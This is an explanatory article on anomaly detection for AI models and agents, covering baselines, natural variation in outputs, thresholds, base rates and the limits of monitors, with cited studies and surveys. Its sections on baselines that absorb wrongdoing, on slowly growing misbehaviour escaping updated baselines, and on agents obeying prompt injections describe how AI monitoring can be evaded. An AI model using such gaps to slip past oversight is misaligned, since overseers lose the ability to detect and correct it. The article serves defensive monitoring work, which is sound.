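# Anomaly detection on patterns of behaviour in AI systems whose outputs vary

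## Requests, patterns and kinds of anomaly

Anomaly detection is the search for data that do not fit an established description of normal behaviour. Banks use it to find stolen credit cards, and network operators use it to find intruders. AI developers now apply it to their models' answers, to the actions of AI agents (language models that run in a loop and call software tools until they finish a task), and to how customers use both. All of these vary a great deal even when nothing is wrong, which is a major reason the subject is difficult.

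In October 2024 the AI developer Anthropic released a feature that lets its model Claude operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how the company monitors the feature and gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user could be testing an interface or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with false clicks. The request and the response read the same in both cases, so the useful evidence is in the user's other activity, such as how many clicks the account ordered and on which pages.

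A request-level signal is a score or flag computed from a single request and its response. A pattern-level signal is a score computed from many requests or actions taken together. Adding up request-level signals does not always produce a useful pattern-level signal. For example, if each click gets a harm score of zero, the total for ten thousand clicks is also zero.

### The unit of analysis

A detector's unit of analysis is whatever it classifies as normal or anomalous. The smallest unit in common use is a single request and its response.

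The session is the next level up, and covers a whole conversation or agent task. An agent's trajectory is the ordered record of what it read, said and did during one task. *TraceAegis* (2025), a detector for agents, labels a complete execution path as normal or abnormal. Its input is the sequence of tool calls with their inputs and outputs, which an operator can log at the network gateway without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning. Other detectors also identify the step that went wrong, and the survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) sorts detectors by this difference in resolution.

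The account is the level above the session and covers everything one customer did over days or weeks. Anthropic mostly monitors computer use at this level, with a model that summarises single interactions and then summarises the summaries.

Some activity only becomes visible across a group of accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three AI laboratories of collecting Claude's answers in bulk to train their own models, through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy software developer might reach. A campaign is related activity by one actor, possibly spread over many sessions and accounts. To treat a campaign as one unit, the monitor needs linkage, which is evidence that separate requests came from the same actor. Anthropic cites internet addresses, request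 metadata and, in one case, shared payment methods. Anthropic made both the count and the attribution itself.

The unit can also be a period of time, with all users' traffic combined. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, gives the example of a content-moderation system that starts to flag far more or far fewer posts than usual. Each decision may look defensible even if the week's decisions as a whole are unusual.

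A monitor that judges larger units, such as whole sessions instead of single requests, has more evidence but reaches its verdict later. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, describe a monitor of agents by which part of the record it receives, at which messages it gives a score, and how it computes that score. The timing of the scores matters because some harms are irreversible. Nobody can recall data that an agent has already sent to a stranger, so a correct verdict at the end of the session may be of very little use.

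### The model and the people who use it

A monitor may track how the model behaves or how people use it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, distinguishes functionality monitoring, which measures whether a system continues to work as intended, from security monitoring, which measures where it is open to attack and misuse.

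The behaviour of a model and of its users varies even without any fault or ill will, and these differences are called natural variation. AI outputs are typically non-deterministic, as Rao and colleagues note, so a model may respond quite differently to identical input. Its users also differ in more ways than any test before release can reproduce.

In practice the two are hard to separate. When the moderation system in the Turing Institute's example flags twice as many posts as before, the model may have changed, someone may be attacking it, or the public may simply be posting different things. An operator would repair the model in the first case, block the attacker in the second, and perhaps do nothing in the third.

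Pramod and colleagues showed that a monitor's accuracy can depend heavily on what it scores. They tested monitors on prompt injection, in which material that an agent reads, such as an email, contains a planted instruction. The agent received the instruction in both the harmful and the harmless records, but obeyed it only in the harmful ones. Monitors that scored the content of the conversation ranked a harmful record above a harmless one about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Monitors that scored the agent's own action did so 99% of the time. A language model wrote these actions on request, which may have made them unusually easy to tell apart, so the 99% figure warrants some caution. The 52% figure is easier to believe, because both kinds of record contained the planted text.

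### Point, contextual and collective anomalies

Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009), in *Anomaly Detection*, a survey that covers uses from fraud to medicine, sort anomalies into three types.

A **point anomaly** is a single item that is abnormal compared with the rest of the data. One example is a card payment far above anything the cardholder usually spends. An AI equivalent would be a page of source code in a reply to one passenger from a railway's customer-service assistant that had only ever discussed tickets and delays.

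A **contextual anomaly** is abnormal in one context and normal in another. If a shopper usually spends $100 a week but spends $1,000 in Christmas week every year, a $1,000 bill in a week of July is an anomaly. To define a contextual anomaly, an analyst has to split each item's attributes into those that fix the context (the date) and those that describe the behaviour (the amount). For an AI agent, the behaviour might be sending an email and the context might be the user's instructions. An email that would be normal if the user had asked for it is anomalous if the user only wanted a summary of the inbox.

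A **collective anomaly** is a set of events that are abnormal together, although each looks normal alone. Chandola and colleagues illustrate it with an electrocardiogram in which a low reading would be normal for an instant but lasts too long. In an AI example from Anthropic's account of the three laboratories, one prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and reason transparently from real data, an instruction any company might write. According to Anthropic, the pattern became clear when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability.

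Collective anomalies can occur only in data whose items are related, such as by order in time or a common owner. If a monitor discards those relations, no later analysis can detect the anomaly. Chandola and colleagues also note that most research up to 2009 dealt with point anomalies, and they left methods for collective anomalies out of their survey because these need separate treatment.

The type of an anomaly depends on the unit of analysis. The click farm is a collective anomaly among requests. Counting clicks per account per day makes it a point anomaly among accounts, because one account's count is far above the others. Much of pattern-level detection consists of finding a unit, and a quantity to compute for it, that turns a hard collective problem into an easier point problem.

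### Rules, classifiers and anomaly detectors

The simplest way to reach a verdict is to apply a fixed rule. A request-level rule blocks or flags any single request that meets a stated condition, such as an agent's attempt to delete a live database. It needs no training data, but someone has to think of the condition in advance.

A classifier learns the condition from examples that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless, then predicts the label for new items. Classifiers that screen the traffic of language models are often called guard models. Chandola and colleagues describe two persistent problems with this approach: harmful examples are scarce, and the available ones rarely represent every form the harm can take.

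An anomaly detector, in the strict sense used here, works from examples of normal behaviour only. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes one for prompts, built from about 40,000 harmless examples without needing any harmful ones. Three language models convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The detector measures how a new prompt lies relative to its nearest neighbours among the harmless ones, and compares those measurements with the values that harmless prompts usually produce. Less typical measurements give a higher anomaly score. Some detectors don't need labels even for the normal data, because they assume that normal items far outnumber anomalies. Chandola and colleagues warn that these detectors raise many false alarms when that assumption is false.

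*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes guard models, which check whether something is safe, from anomaly detectors, which check whether it resembles what they have seen before. A harmless request may be unfamiliar because it is in a rare language, and a harmful one may look familiar because that kind of abuse was already common when the developers collected their normal examples.

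Anomaly detection and fixed rules can each be applied to single requests or to patterns. The detector in *Trust The Typical* checks one prompt at a time for anomalies, and a cap on how many messages an account may send per hour is a fixed rule applied to a pattern.

### Thresholds and errors

Classifiers and anomaly detectors usually produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the monitor flags the unit. A flag may block the activity, or it may lead to escalation, which passes the unit to a slower and more careful check by a model or a person. Suppose a monitor judges 1,000 sessions, of which 100 are truly harmful:

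| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless sessions | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| All sessions | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |

Four quantities follow from the counts:

- The base rate is the share of units that are truly harmful before any detector has looked, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- Recall is the share of harmful units that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%.
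- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless units that it flags, here 18 of 900, or 2%.
- Precision is the share of flagged units that are truly harmful, here 80 of 98, or about 82%.

A lower threshold flags more harmful and harmless cases alike, so recall and the false-positive rate rise together. Precision also depends on the base rate, so it falls as harm becomes rarer, even if the detector doesn't change. Each rate is also specific to the unit it is measured on. A false-positive rate of 2% on requests creates a very different workload for reviewers than a rate of 2% on accounts.

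Because the threshold is adjustable, a recall figure means little without its false-positive rate. Researchers fix one and report the other, but they fix it at different levels. Pramod and colleagues report recall with the false-positive rate held below 10%, while Feng and colleagues set their threshold to flag 1% of safe conversations of a familiar kind. On a million harmless sessions, the first approach allows up to 100,000 false alarms and the second about 10,000, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

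These measures allow some comparison of anomaly detectors with classifiers. Ganguly and colleagues report false positives at 95% recall. In a test using a standard collection of offensive language, their detector flagged 2.0% of harmless prompts, against 75.2% for the best competing method. This gap probably overstates the detector's advantage, because the harmful texts came from that collection and the harmless ones from a separate set of instructions to AI assistants. Part of the detector's score could therefore reflect a difference in style.

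In a harder test, Feng and colleagues trained their own monitors on data that excluded seven kinds of failure, including extreme flattery and lies about failed tool calls, and then tested the monitors on those failures. The guard model alone had an average recall of 39%. Adding anomaly detectors raised it to 45%, a larger gain than they got from a guard model with twenty times as many parameters, but more than half of the failures still went undetected. The 1% false-alarm budget also covers only familiar traffic. To measure false alarms on unusual but harmless traffic, the benchmark includes 500 safe conversations in machine-translated Swahili. Once developers find such cases, they can add them to the training data, after which the cases no longer count as unusual.

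The practice of comparing behaviour with a statistical record of past behaviour comes from computer security. Denning (1987) proposed a system for detecting break-ins, based on the hypothesis that security violations show up as abnormal patterns in a computer's audit records, its log of who did what. The system keeps statistical profiles of how each subject (such as a user) behaves towards each object (such as a file), and has rules for learning these profiles from the log and detecting departures from them. The model is not specific to any computer system or type of intrusion. Monitors of AI systems also need a description of normal behaviour, called a baseline, to compare new behaviour with.

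## Why normal behaviour varies and how a baseline is drawn

How wide a baseline has to be depends on the amount of natural variation, which has several sources in AI systems.

### One request, many answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance of being drawn. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so in theory the same request always produces the same answer.

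AI models often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes asking the open model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. The model gave 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

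An AI model can give different outputs for the same input because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 8 and then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the output can change too.

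When Thinking Machines Lab used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, this change slowed a batch of work from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34%. An operator who accepts the slowdown still gets identical answers only to identical requests, and two users rarely word a request in exactly the same way.

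*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) cites work by Sclar and colleagues (2024) in which superficial changes to a prompt's formatting caused large swings in models' results. A monitor that compares answers word for word with a stored example would therefore raise frequent false alarms.

### Agents that take different routes

An agent's choice of tools also varies. Yagubyan gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, and ran each task ten times per model. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so the differences between runs came from the models and the servers that ran them.

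Yagubyan compared the order of tools in two runs by counting the tool names that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one sequence into the other, dividing this count by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracting the result from 1. For example, turning "search, read, send" into "search, send" takes one deletion, and the longer sequence has three tools, so the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The average similarity across all tasks and models was 0.87. The agents' inputs to the tools, such as search terms and dates, overlapped less, with an average of 0.69. The final replies were identical less than 5% of the time.

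Vague requests increased the variation. The overlap between inputs averaged 0.52 on tasks like "help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" and 0.72 on clearer tasks.

Most of the variation in inputs was harmless, such as a search for "alice" instead of "Alice". But a model completed the task correctly 90% of the time when it used a stable sequence of tools, and 61% of the time when the sequence was less stable. This suggests that a baseline of tool sequences is more useful than one of exact inputs or replies. However, even the hard tasks took only about three tool calls on average, which left little room for the order to vary. A difficult task might also cause both unstable sequences and errors.

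*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models on 200 questions that require facts from several documents. Over ten runs of the same question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took an average of 2.3 distinct sequences of actions and Llama 3.1 70B took 4.2. Temperature explains only part of this variation. In a smaller test with five runs per question at temperature zero, Claude always took the same sequence for a given question, but Llama still averaged 2.3.

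The gap also appeared on coding tasks, which take more steps. The standard deviation of the number of steps, which measures how far runs typically lie from the average, was 18% of the average for Claude and 69% for Llama. A baseline wide enough for Llama would therefore be far too wide for Claude.

### Users, hours and updates

Much of the variation comes from what people ask for. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) found that coding agents can use far more tokens on less common programming languages than on popular ones. If a company hires a team that writes in such a language, the company's average token use will rise even though each agent behaves as it did before.

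Activity also varies with the time of day. *LEGION* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents investigate security records, gives each job role its own typical login hours. Clinical staff work in three shifts, while compliance analysts mostly log in during the day. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an opinion article by an executive at the security company Exabeam, points out that activity at 3 am might be suspicious for an employee but normal for an agent. Other agents only work when someone asks them to, so their activity would rise and fall with their users' working day.

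Normal behaviour can also change when the model changes. On the coding tasks in Mehta's study, GPT-5 averaged 10.5 steps and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 81.8, although both used the same harness (the software that runs the model in a loop and connects it to tools). An operator who replaced GPT-5 with Gemini would see roughly eight times as many steps without any fault or attack. Two versions of one model may well differ less than these models, which come from different companies.

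Changing the harness can have a similar effect. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a comparison in which the cost of a finished software feature varied about 2.5-fold across harnesses for the same model and feature.

### Variation within a task and between tasks

The law of total variance divides variation into two parts. Variance is the square of the standard deviation. If X is the number of tool calls in a session and T is the type of task, then:

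Var(X) = E[Var(X | T)] + Var(E[X | T])

The first term is the average variance within each type of task. The second is the variance between the averages of the different types.

Suppose an agent spends half its sessions looking up orders, which takes 5 tool calls on average, and the other half repairing programs, which takes 60. The standard deviations are 2 and 12. A common rule of thumb sets the limit at three standard deviations above the average:

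| | Average calls | Standard deviation | Variance | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookups | 5 | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Program repairs | 60 | 12 | 144 | 96 |
| All sessions | 32.5 | 28.8 | 830.25 | 119 |

The average variance within a type is (4 + 144) / 2 = 74. Each type's average lies 27.5 calls from the overall average of 32.5, so the variance between types is 27.5² = 756.25. The two add up to a total variance of 830.25, and about 91% of it comes from the difference between lookups and repairs.

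A monitor with a single limit of 119 calls would not flag an order lookup that made 100 calls, even though that is twenty times the usual number. If the operator lowered the limit to 20 to catch it, the monitor would flag nearly every program repair. With a separate limit for each type of task, the monitor would flag the 100-call lookup and let an ordinary repair continue.

Real agents vary widely, both between tasks and between runs of the same task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran agents built on eight models four times on each of 500 real software problems. The problem that used the most tokens took about 7 million more on average than the one that used the fewest. When the same model repeated the same problem, the run that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, and in extreme cases up to 30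 times as many.

Bai and colleagues find that runs of expensive problems differ more from each other than runs of cheap ones, though they don't report how much of the total variance falls within problems and how much between them. The comparison combines all eight models, so some of the spread reflects differences between models. Still, it suggests that each group needs its own estimate of spread as well as its own average.

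### Building a baseline

To build a baseline, an operator first picks a reference window, the period whose records serve as examples of normal behaviour. The window should cover at least the daily and weekly cycles. A longer window includes more unusual but legitimate behaviour, though its oldest records may come from a model or set of users that has since changed. Some legitimate patterns don't fit in any convenient window. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* quotes a healthcare security leader whose authorised users may log in several times in three months and then stay away for up to a year.

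The operator then groups records that should show similar behaviour, for example by job role or type of task. In *LEGION*, each role has its own average and spread for activities like email and file access. Compliance analysts sometimes read many files at once as part of their job, which could look like data theft if the monitor compared them with everyone else.

The groups have to be based on traits that predict behaviour, and people can be poor at judging which traits do. Bai and colleagues compared token use with experts' estimates of how long a professional developer would need for each problem. The two were only weakly related. Of the problems rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. Grouping by model or programming language is probably safer, because researchers have measured large differences between models and between languages.

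The operator needs a limit for each group. The rule of three standard deviations works well for symmetrical, bell-shaped data, but token use has a long tail, with some runs using far more tokens than most. The operator can instead use a quantile, which doesn't require the data to have a particular shape. The 99% quantile is the value that 99% of the reference observations don't exceed. If an operator sorts 1,000 normal lookups from fewest to most tool calls, the limit is roughly the 990th value. About 1% of future lookups will exceed it, as long as they resemble the past ones.

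Estimating high quantiles takes a lot of data, however. Suppose a group has n normal observations and the monitor flags anything above the highest. A new normal observation is equally likely to hold any rank among the n + 1 values, so the monitor flags it with probability 1/(n + 1). To get a false-positive rate of 1%, an operator needs at least 99 normal observations in every group. If 1,000 normal sessions are spread evenly over 50 groups, each group has only 20, and even a limit set at the highest observation would flag about 4.8% of new normal sessions. Finer groups remove more of the variation between tasks but leave fewer examples for setting each limit.

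If a language model scores the sessions, its own inconsistency also becomes part of the baseline. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, had a model grade the same recordings of two agents three times. Across the three gradings, the agents' success rates had standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 percentage points. These rates are averages over the whole benchmark, so the grades of single sessions may vary much more.

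### New agents and updated models

A new agent has no history to compare its behaviour with, a problem known as a cold start. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a monitor with two parts. When a task begins, one part extracts a graph of what the task requires and then checks each tool call against it, so it needs no record of the agent's past. The other part models behaviour during the session and starts scoring only at the 20th event.

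Because of this delay, the behavioural part was active for only 10% of events in test sessions of about 20 tool calls, compared with 61% in sessions of about 51 calls. The researchers had to join many tasks together to get sessions this long, because a single task in the original test set took only three to five calls and would have ended before scoring began.

A new agent can borrow the baseline of its group until it has enough records of its own. A standard statistical method gradually shifts the weight from one to the other:

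estimate = (n × agent's own average + k × group average) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of tasks the agent has completed and k controls how long the group's average outweighs the agent's own. Suppose k is 20, the group averages 60 tool calls and the new agent averages 30. After 5 tasks the estimate is 54, and after 100 tasks it is 35. This keeps the operator from drawing strong conclusions from a few tasks, but during the first weeks the monitor may fail to flag behaviour that is normal for the group and very strange for this agent.

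Some agents never build up a history. A security chief quoted by Help Net Security gave the example of AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. His team might see the network traffic and still not know which agent caused it. For agents that exist for a single job, the operator can keep a baseline only for the type of job or for whoever launches them.

An update to the model causes another cold start, because the old limits may no longer fit. If the new version takes more steps, the monitor will flag normal sessions, and if it takes fewer, the old limit will be too high to detect much. To avoid this, an operator can store the model version with every record and keep a separate baseline for each version. Running the new version on a fixed set of tasks before release provides some early data, although real users will ask for things that the test tasks don't cover. If an outside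 company supplies the model and changes it without notice, the operator first needs a statistical test to detect the change.

### Baselines that absorb wrongdoing

A reference window can contain wrongdoing that nobody noticed, and the monitor will then learn it as normal. *TraceAegis* offers some protection by using a language model to merge many observed behaviours into general rules, with instructions to keep the conditions that appear in most examples and remove outliers. This should work if the wrongdoing is rare. But if an agent has misbehaved regularly since its first day, its misbehaviour will be common enough to keep, and the model may remove legitimate exceptions as outliers.

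A baseline can also become contaminated later, if the monitor keeps updating it with new data. Some updating is necessary because users and models change. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study that draws on expert interviews about detecting AI systems that have escaped human control, concludes that defenders must constantly update their baselines. But if the monitor learns from everything it doesn't flag, a slow change in behaviour can shift the baseline with it.

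If a fault makes an agent read 2% more files each week, a monitor that compares each week with the previous one will find only a 2% increase, which is well within natural variation. After a year the agent will be reading 2.8 times as many files per week as at the start (1.02⁵² ≈ 2.8), and the monitor will have raised no alarm. Deliberate wrongdoing that grows slowly can escape notice for the same reason.

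The usual remedy is to keep a frozen reference as well, which is a copy of the baseline from a period that people have checked. The monitor never updates this copy automatically, and it compares new behaviour with both baselines. The updated baseline is better for finding sudden changes, while the frozen reference reveals changes that have built up over months. In the example, the number of files would be 50% above the frozen reference after about 20 weeks.

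A frozen reference becomes outdated, though. If the company doubles the agent's workload, the monitor will report a large deviation every week until someone replaces the reference. A person therefore has to decide whether the accumulated change is legitimate. Operators can also keep flagged sessions out of the relearning data until someone has reviewed them, but this does not affect sessions that the monitor never flagged.

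There is little evidence on how well detectors handle very slow changes. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* includes test sessions in which the mix of tasks gradually shifts away from the user's usual mix. Each shift happens within one session of 20 to 30 tasks, so the test can't show what would happen to a baseline that relearns over months.

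### The November 2026 survey

Many companies have only begun to build baselines for agents. Abnormal AI, which sells security software that analyses behaviour, commissioned a survey for a report it published in November 2026. The respondents were 525 cybersecurity professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, according to IT Brew. Abnormal AI says 46% of them rated their organisations not at all effective at establishing what is normal behaviour for AI agents. About two in five chose "very" or "extremely" effective, according to Help Net Security, so few gave an answer in between.

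In a survey reported by IT Brew, about 76% of respondents said their organisations keep baselines for users' sign-ins, but only around half said so for AI agents. However, 87% of security teams described their baselining as mostly or comprehensively in operation, which is hard to reconcile with the low figure for agents unless the respondents were mainly thinking of human users. Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that many organisations lack a good inventory of their agents, which they would need before they could baseline them.

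Just over half of the respondents said they typically need at least four hours after detecting an anomaly to finish the investigation and repair. This figure covers all behavioural anomalies, including those of human users. Respondents to a separate survey of 600 security chiefs by another vendor, Trellix, gave longer estimates of about seven hours to detect an incident involving an insider and another eight to respond (Help Net Security, *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*, 2026). Most of them count AI agents as insiders.

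Both vendors sell products for this problem, so they have an interest in making it look serious. The answers are also self-assessments, and nobody tested whether the organisations that called themselves effective could detect a misbehaving agent. The times are plausible, because an investigator has to find out what the agent's task was before judging whether it had a reason to open a particular file.

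## Rare harms and the false-alarm problem

When each investigation takes hours, a security team can't handle many false alarms. Harmful requests and sessions are usually rare, so even a monitor that seldom flags harmless ones can raise far more false alarms than true alarms.

### Precision at a low base rate

Precision follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Harmful units that the monitor flags make up b × r of all units, and harmless units that it flags make up (1 − b) × f. Precision is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two:

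precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The monitor in the earlier example of 1,000 sessions had a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%. Its precision was 82% when 10% of sessions were harmful. If only 1 session in 1,000 were harmful, its precision would be about 4%.

The formula is easier to interpret as odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = b / (1 − b) × r / f

A flag multiplies the odds of harm by r/f, which is 40 for this monitor. Odds of 1 to 9 become about 4 to 1, but odds of 1 to 999 become only about 1 to 25.

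Harm may be much rarer than that in the traffic of a large AI provider. Suppose users send 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor has a recall of 95%. The table shows what happens at different false-positive rates:

| False-positive rate | True alarms per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | about 100,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
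| 0.01% | 95 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 105,000 | 95 | 95 | 50% |

Better recall would barely improve precision. A monitor with a false-positive rate of 1% that caught all 100 harmful requests would still have a precision of only 0.1%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate has to be about as low as the base rate. The table also overstates how well strict thresholds work, because it holds recall at 95% throughout, whereas a stricter threshold normally lowers recall.

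About 99.99995% of the requests that the monitor doesn't flag are harmless, but this is poor evidence that the monitor works, because 99.999% of all requests are harmless.

### Axelsson's argument

People tend to overlook the base rate when they judge such probabilities, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this to the detection of computer break-ins. He imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. He assumed that:

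- the site's computers write 1,000,000 audit records a day;
- one or two people a day try to break in, and he used two for the calculation;
- each attempt affects about 10 records, an estimate he drew from an earlier study of the traces that intrusions leave;
- one security officer, who probably has other duties, handles all the alarms.

In Axelsson's example, two intrusion attempts a day affect 20 of a site's million daily records, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. If a detector catches every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are correct. With a more realistic recall of 70%, about 58% are correct. Axelsson treated each group of 10 records as one event, so the site has 100,000 events a day and this detector raises about one false alarm a day.

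A limit of 100 false alarms a day would allow a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, but only about 2% of the alarms would be correct, because there are at most two real intrusions to find. Axelsson expected the officer to stop paying attention well before the alarms became that unreliable. He concluded that a useful detector needs a false-positive rate on the order of 1 in 100,000 per event, and that this might be unattainable.

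The conclusion depends on how many false alarms a person will tolerate. Axelsson had no experiments on security staff, so in the extended version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), he used studies of operators in power stations, steel mills and similar plants. These suggested that most operators would already have stopped trusting a device if half its alarms were false.

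Axelsson also compared his requirement with published test results. Several detectors had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high, so only between 1 alarm in 10 and 1 in 1,000 would be correct. This group included all the anomaly detectors in the comparison, which were all of one type. Some detectors that looked for signatures of known attacks came close to the requirement. Axelsson doubted that they would do as well in real use, because the harmless traffic in one of the main tests had probably varied too little to cause many false alarms.

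The figure of 1 in 100,000 depends on how common Axelsson assumed break-ins to be, and he called his probabilities subjective. If break-ins were a hundred times more common, a false-positive rate of about 1 in 1,000 would be enough. The same reasoning applies to AI systems, but each operator has to use its own base rate.

### Review capacity

People can check only a limited number of flags. If each flag takes a reviewer five minutes, checking the 100,000 daily flags in the first row of the table would take about 8,300 hours, or more than 1,000 people working eight-hour days.

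Suppose the company can review only 500 flags a day. If reviewers pick them at random from the 100,000, they will find about one harmful request every two days. The company could instead raise the threshold until the monitor flags only 500 requests a day. Even if recall then fell from 95% to 40%, reviewers would find 40 harmful requests a day. When review capacity is limited, a monitor with lower recall can therefore help reviewers find far more harmful requests.

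In their benchmark, Pramod and colleagues assume that the operator has a fixed limit on false positives and look for the monitor that detects the most harm within that limit.

OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents suggests that a company can keep the number of flags manageable. SecurityBrief reports that the system covered tens of millions of internal trajectories in five months. About 1,000 conversations, or around seven a day, triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to human reviewers. Many came from employees testing the system, so there were even fewer genuine problems. OpenAI says the monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. This is only weak evidence of high recall, because employees can't report misbehaviour they never noticed.

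The precision an operator needs also depends on what happens after a flag. A precision of 5% may be acceptable if a flag only triggers a second automatic check, but would be unacceptable if each flag suspended a customer's account.

### Larger units and the Snowflake review

Judging larger units, such as accounts instead of single requests, reduces the number of verdicts. If the 10 million daily requests come from 500,000 accounts, a 1% false-positive rate produces about 5,000 false alarms a day instead of 100,000, although each one takes longer to review.

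Measuring harm by account instead of by request can raise or lower the base rate, depending on how the harm is distributed. If 1 request in 100,000 is harmful and 100 different accounts each send one harmful request, 1 account in 5,000 is harmful. If a single account sends all 100, only 1 account in 500,000 is harmful. Monitoring by account can still help in the second case, because the monitor can add up weak signals from the same account, but its false-positive rate has to be low enough for the lower base rate.

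Snowflake, a company that sells a platform for storing and analysing data, has published results from a detector that judges whole agent sessions. The detector reconstructs the sequence of objectives, decisions and actions in each session and looks for users who direct an agent towards cyber misuse. The company reviewed 610 flagged sessions from its own internal data:

| Outcome of the review | Sessions | Share |
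|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Even if every candidate and unresolved case were a true detection, precision would be 8%. So a monitor can examine a whole session and still raise mostly false alarms.

Most of the false alarms came from legitimate work that uses the same steps as an attack. Snowflake lists defensive security reviews, troubleshooting, permission checks, analysis of telemetry (data that systems record about their own operation) and code optimisation. An engineer checking which accounts can open a database may run the same commands as an intruder looking for a way in. The company found that the model's confidence was a poor substitute for context, which suggests raising the threshold would not have removed many of these false alarms.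 Reviewers had to find out who had authorised the work and whether the agent had stayed within the request.

A software company's engineers probably do more of this kind of work than most users, so the share of false alarms could be lower elsewhere. Snowflake says the results don't represent accuracy in production. The company gives figures only for sessions the detector flagged, so nobody can calculate the detector's recall or false-positive rate from them. The detector isn't necessarily bad, because a monitor with 80% recall and a 2% false-positive rate would have a similar precision if 1 session in 1,000 were harmful, as calculated above.

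### Why balanced test sets mislead

Researchers usually test monitors on data with a large share of harmful examples, because a realistic share would leave too few to measure recall. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of detectors that look for attacks or anomalies in agents' trajectories. In the test sets that mixed harmful and harmless cases, the share of harmful samples ranged from 16% to 86%. None of the evaluations varied that share.

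They then tested their own detectors on simulated agent sessions. One was based on which tools an agent called and on general features of its behaviour, such as trajectory length. It ranked an attacked session above a harmless one 88% of the time. At the chosen threshold, it flagged 77% of attacked sessions and 19% of harmless ones. About half of the test sessions contained attacks, so its precision (the share of flagged sessions that were attacks) works out at about 80%. If 2% of sessions contained attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, with about 12 false alarms for every true one. At 0.1%, it would be 0.4%.

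A detector's measured precision also depends on which harmless examples are in the test set. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of those designed to resemble attacks. At a base rate of 2%, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all of them resembled attacks. Snowflake's engineers produced many harmless sessions that resembled attacks, and a test set without them would have made the company's detector look better than it was.

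Another detector by Abbasi and colleagues used the full text of each session and raised no false alarms on 825 harmless sessions. Much of this success came from quirks in how the benchmark's creators generated the data. For example, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless training sessions and 5% of the attacked ones. When the researchers applied the detector to a different benchmark, it did barely better than chance.

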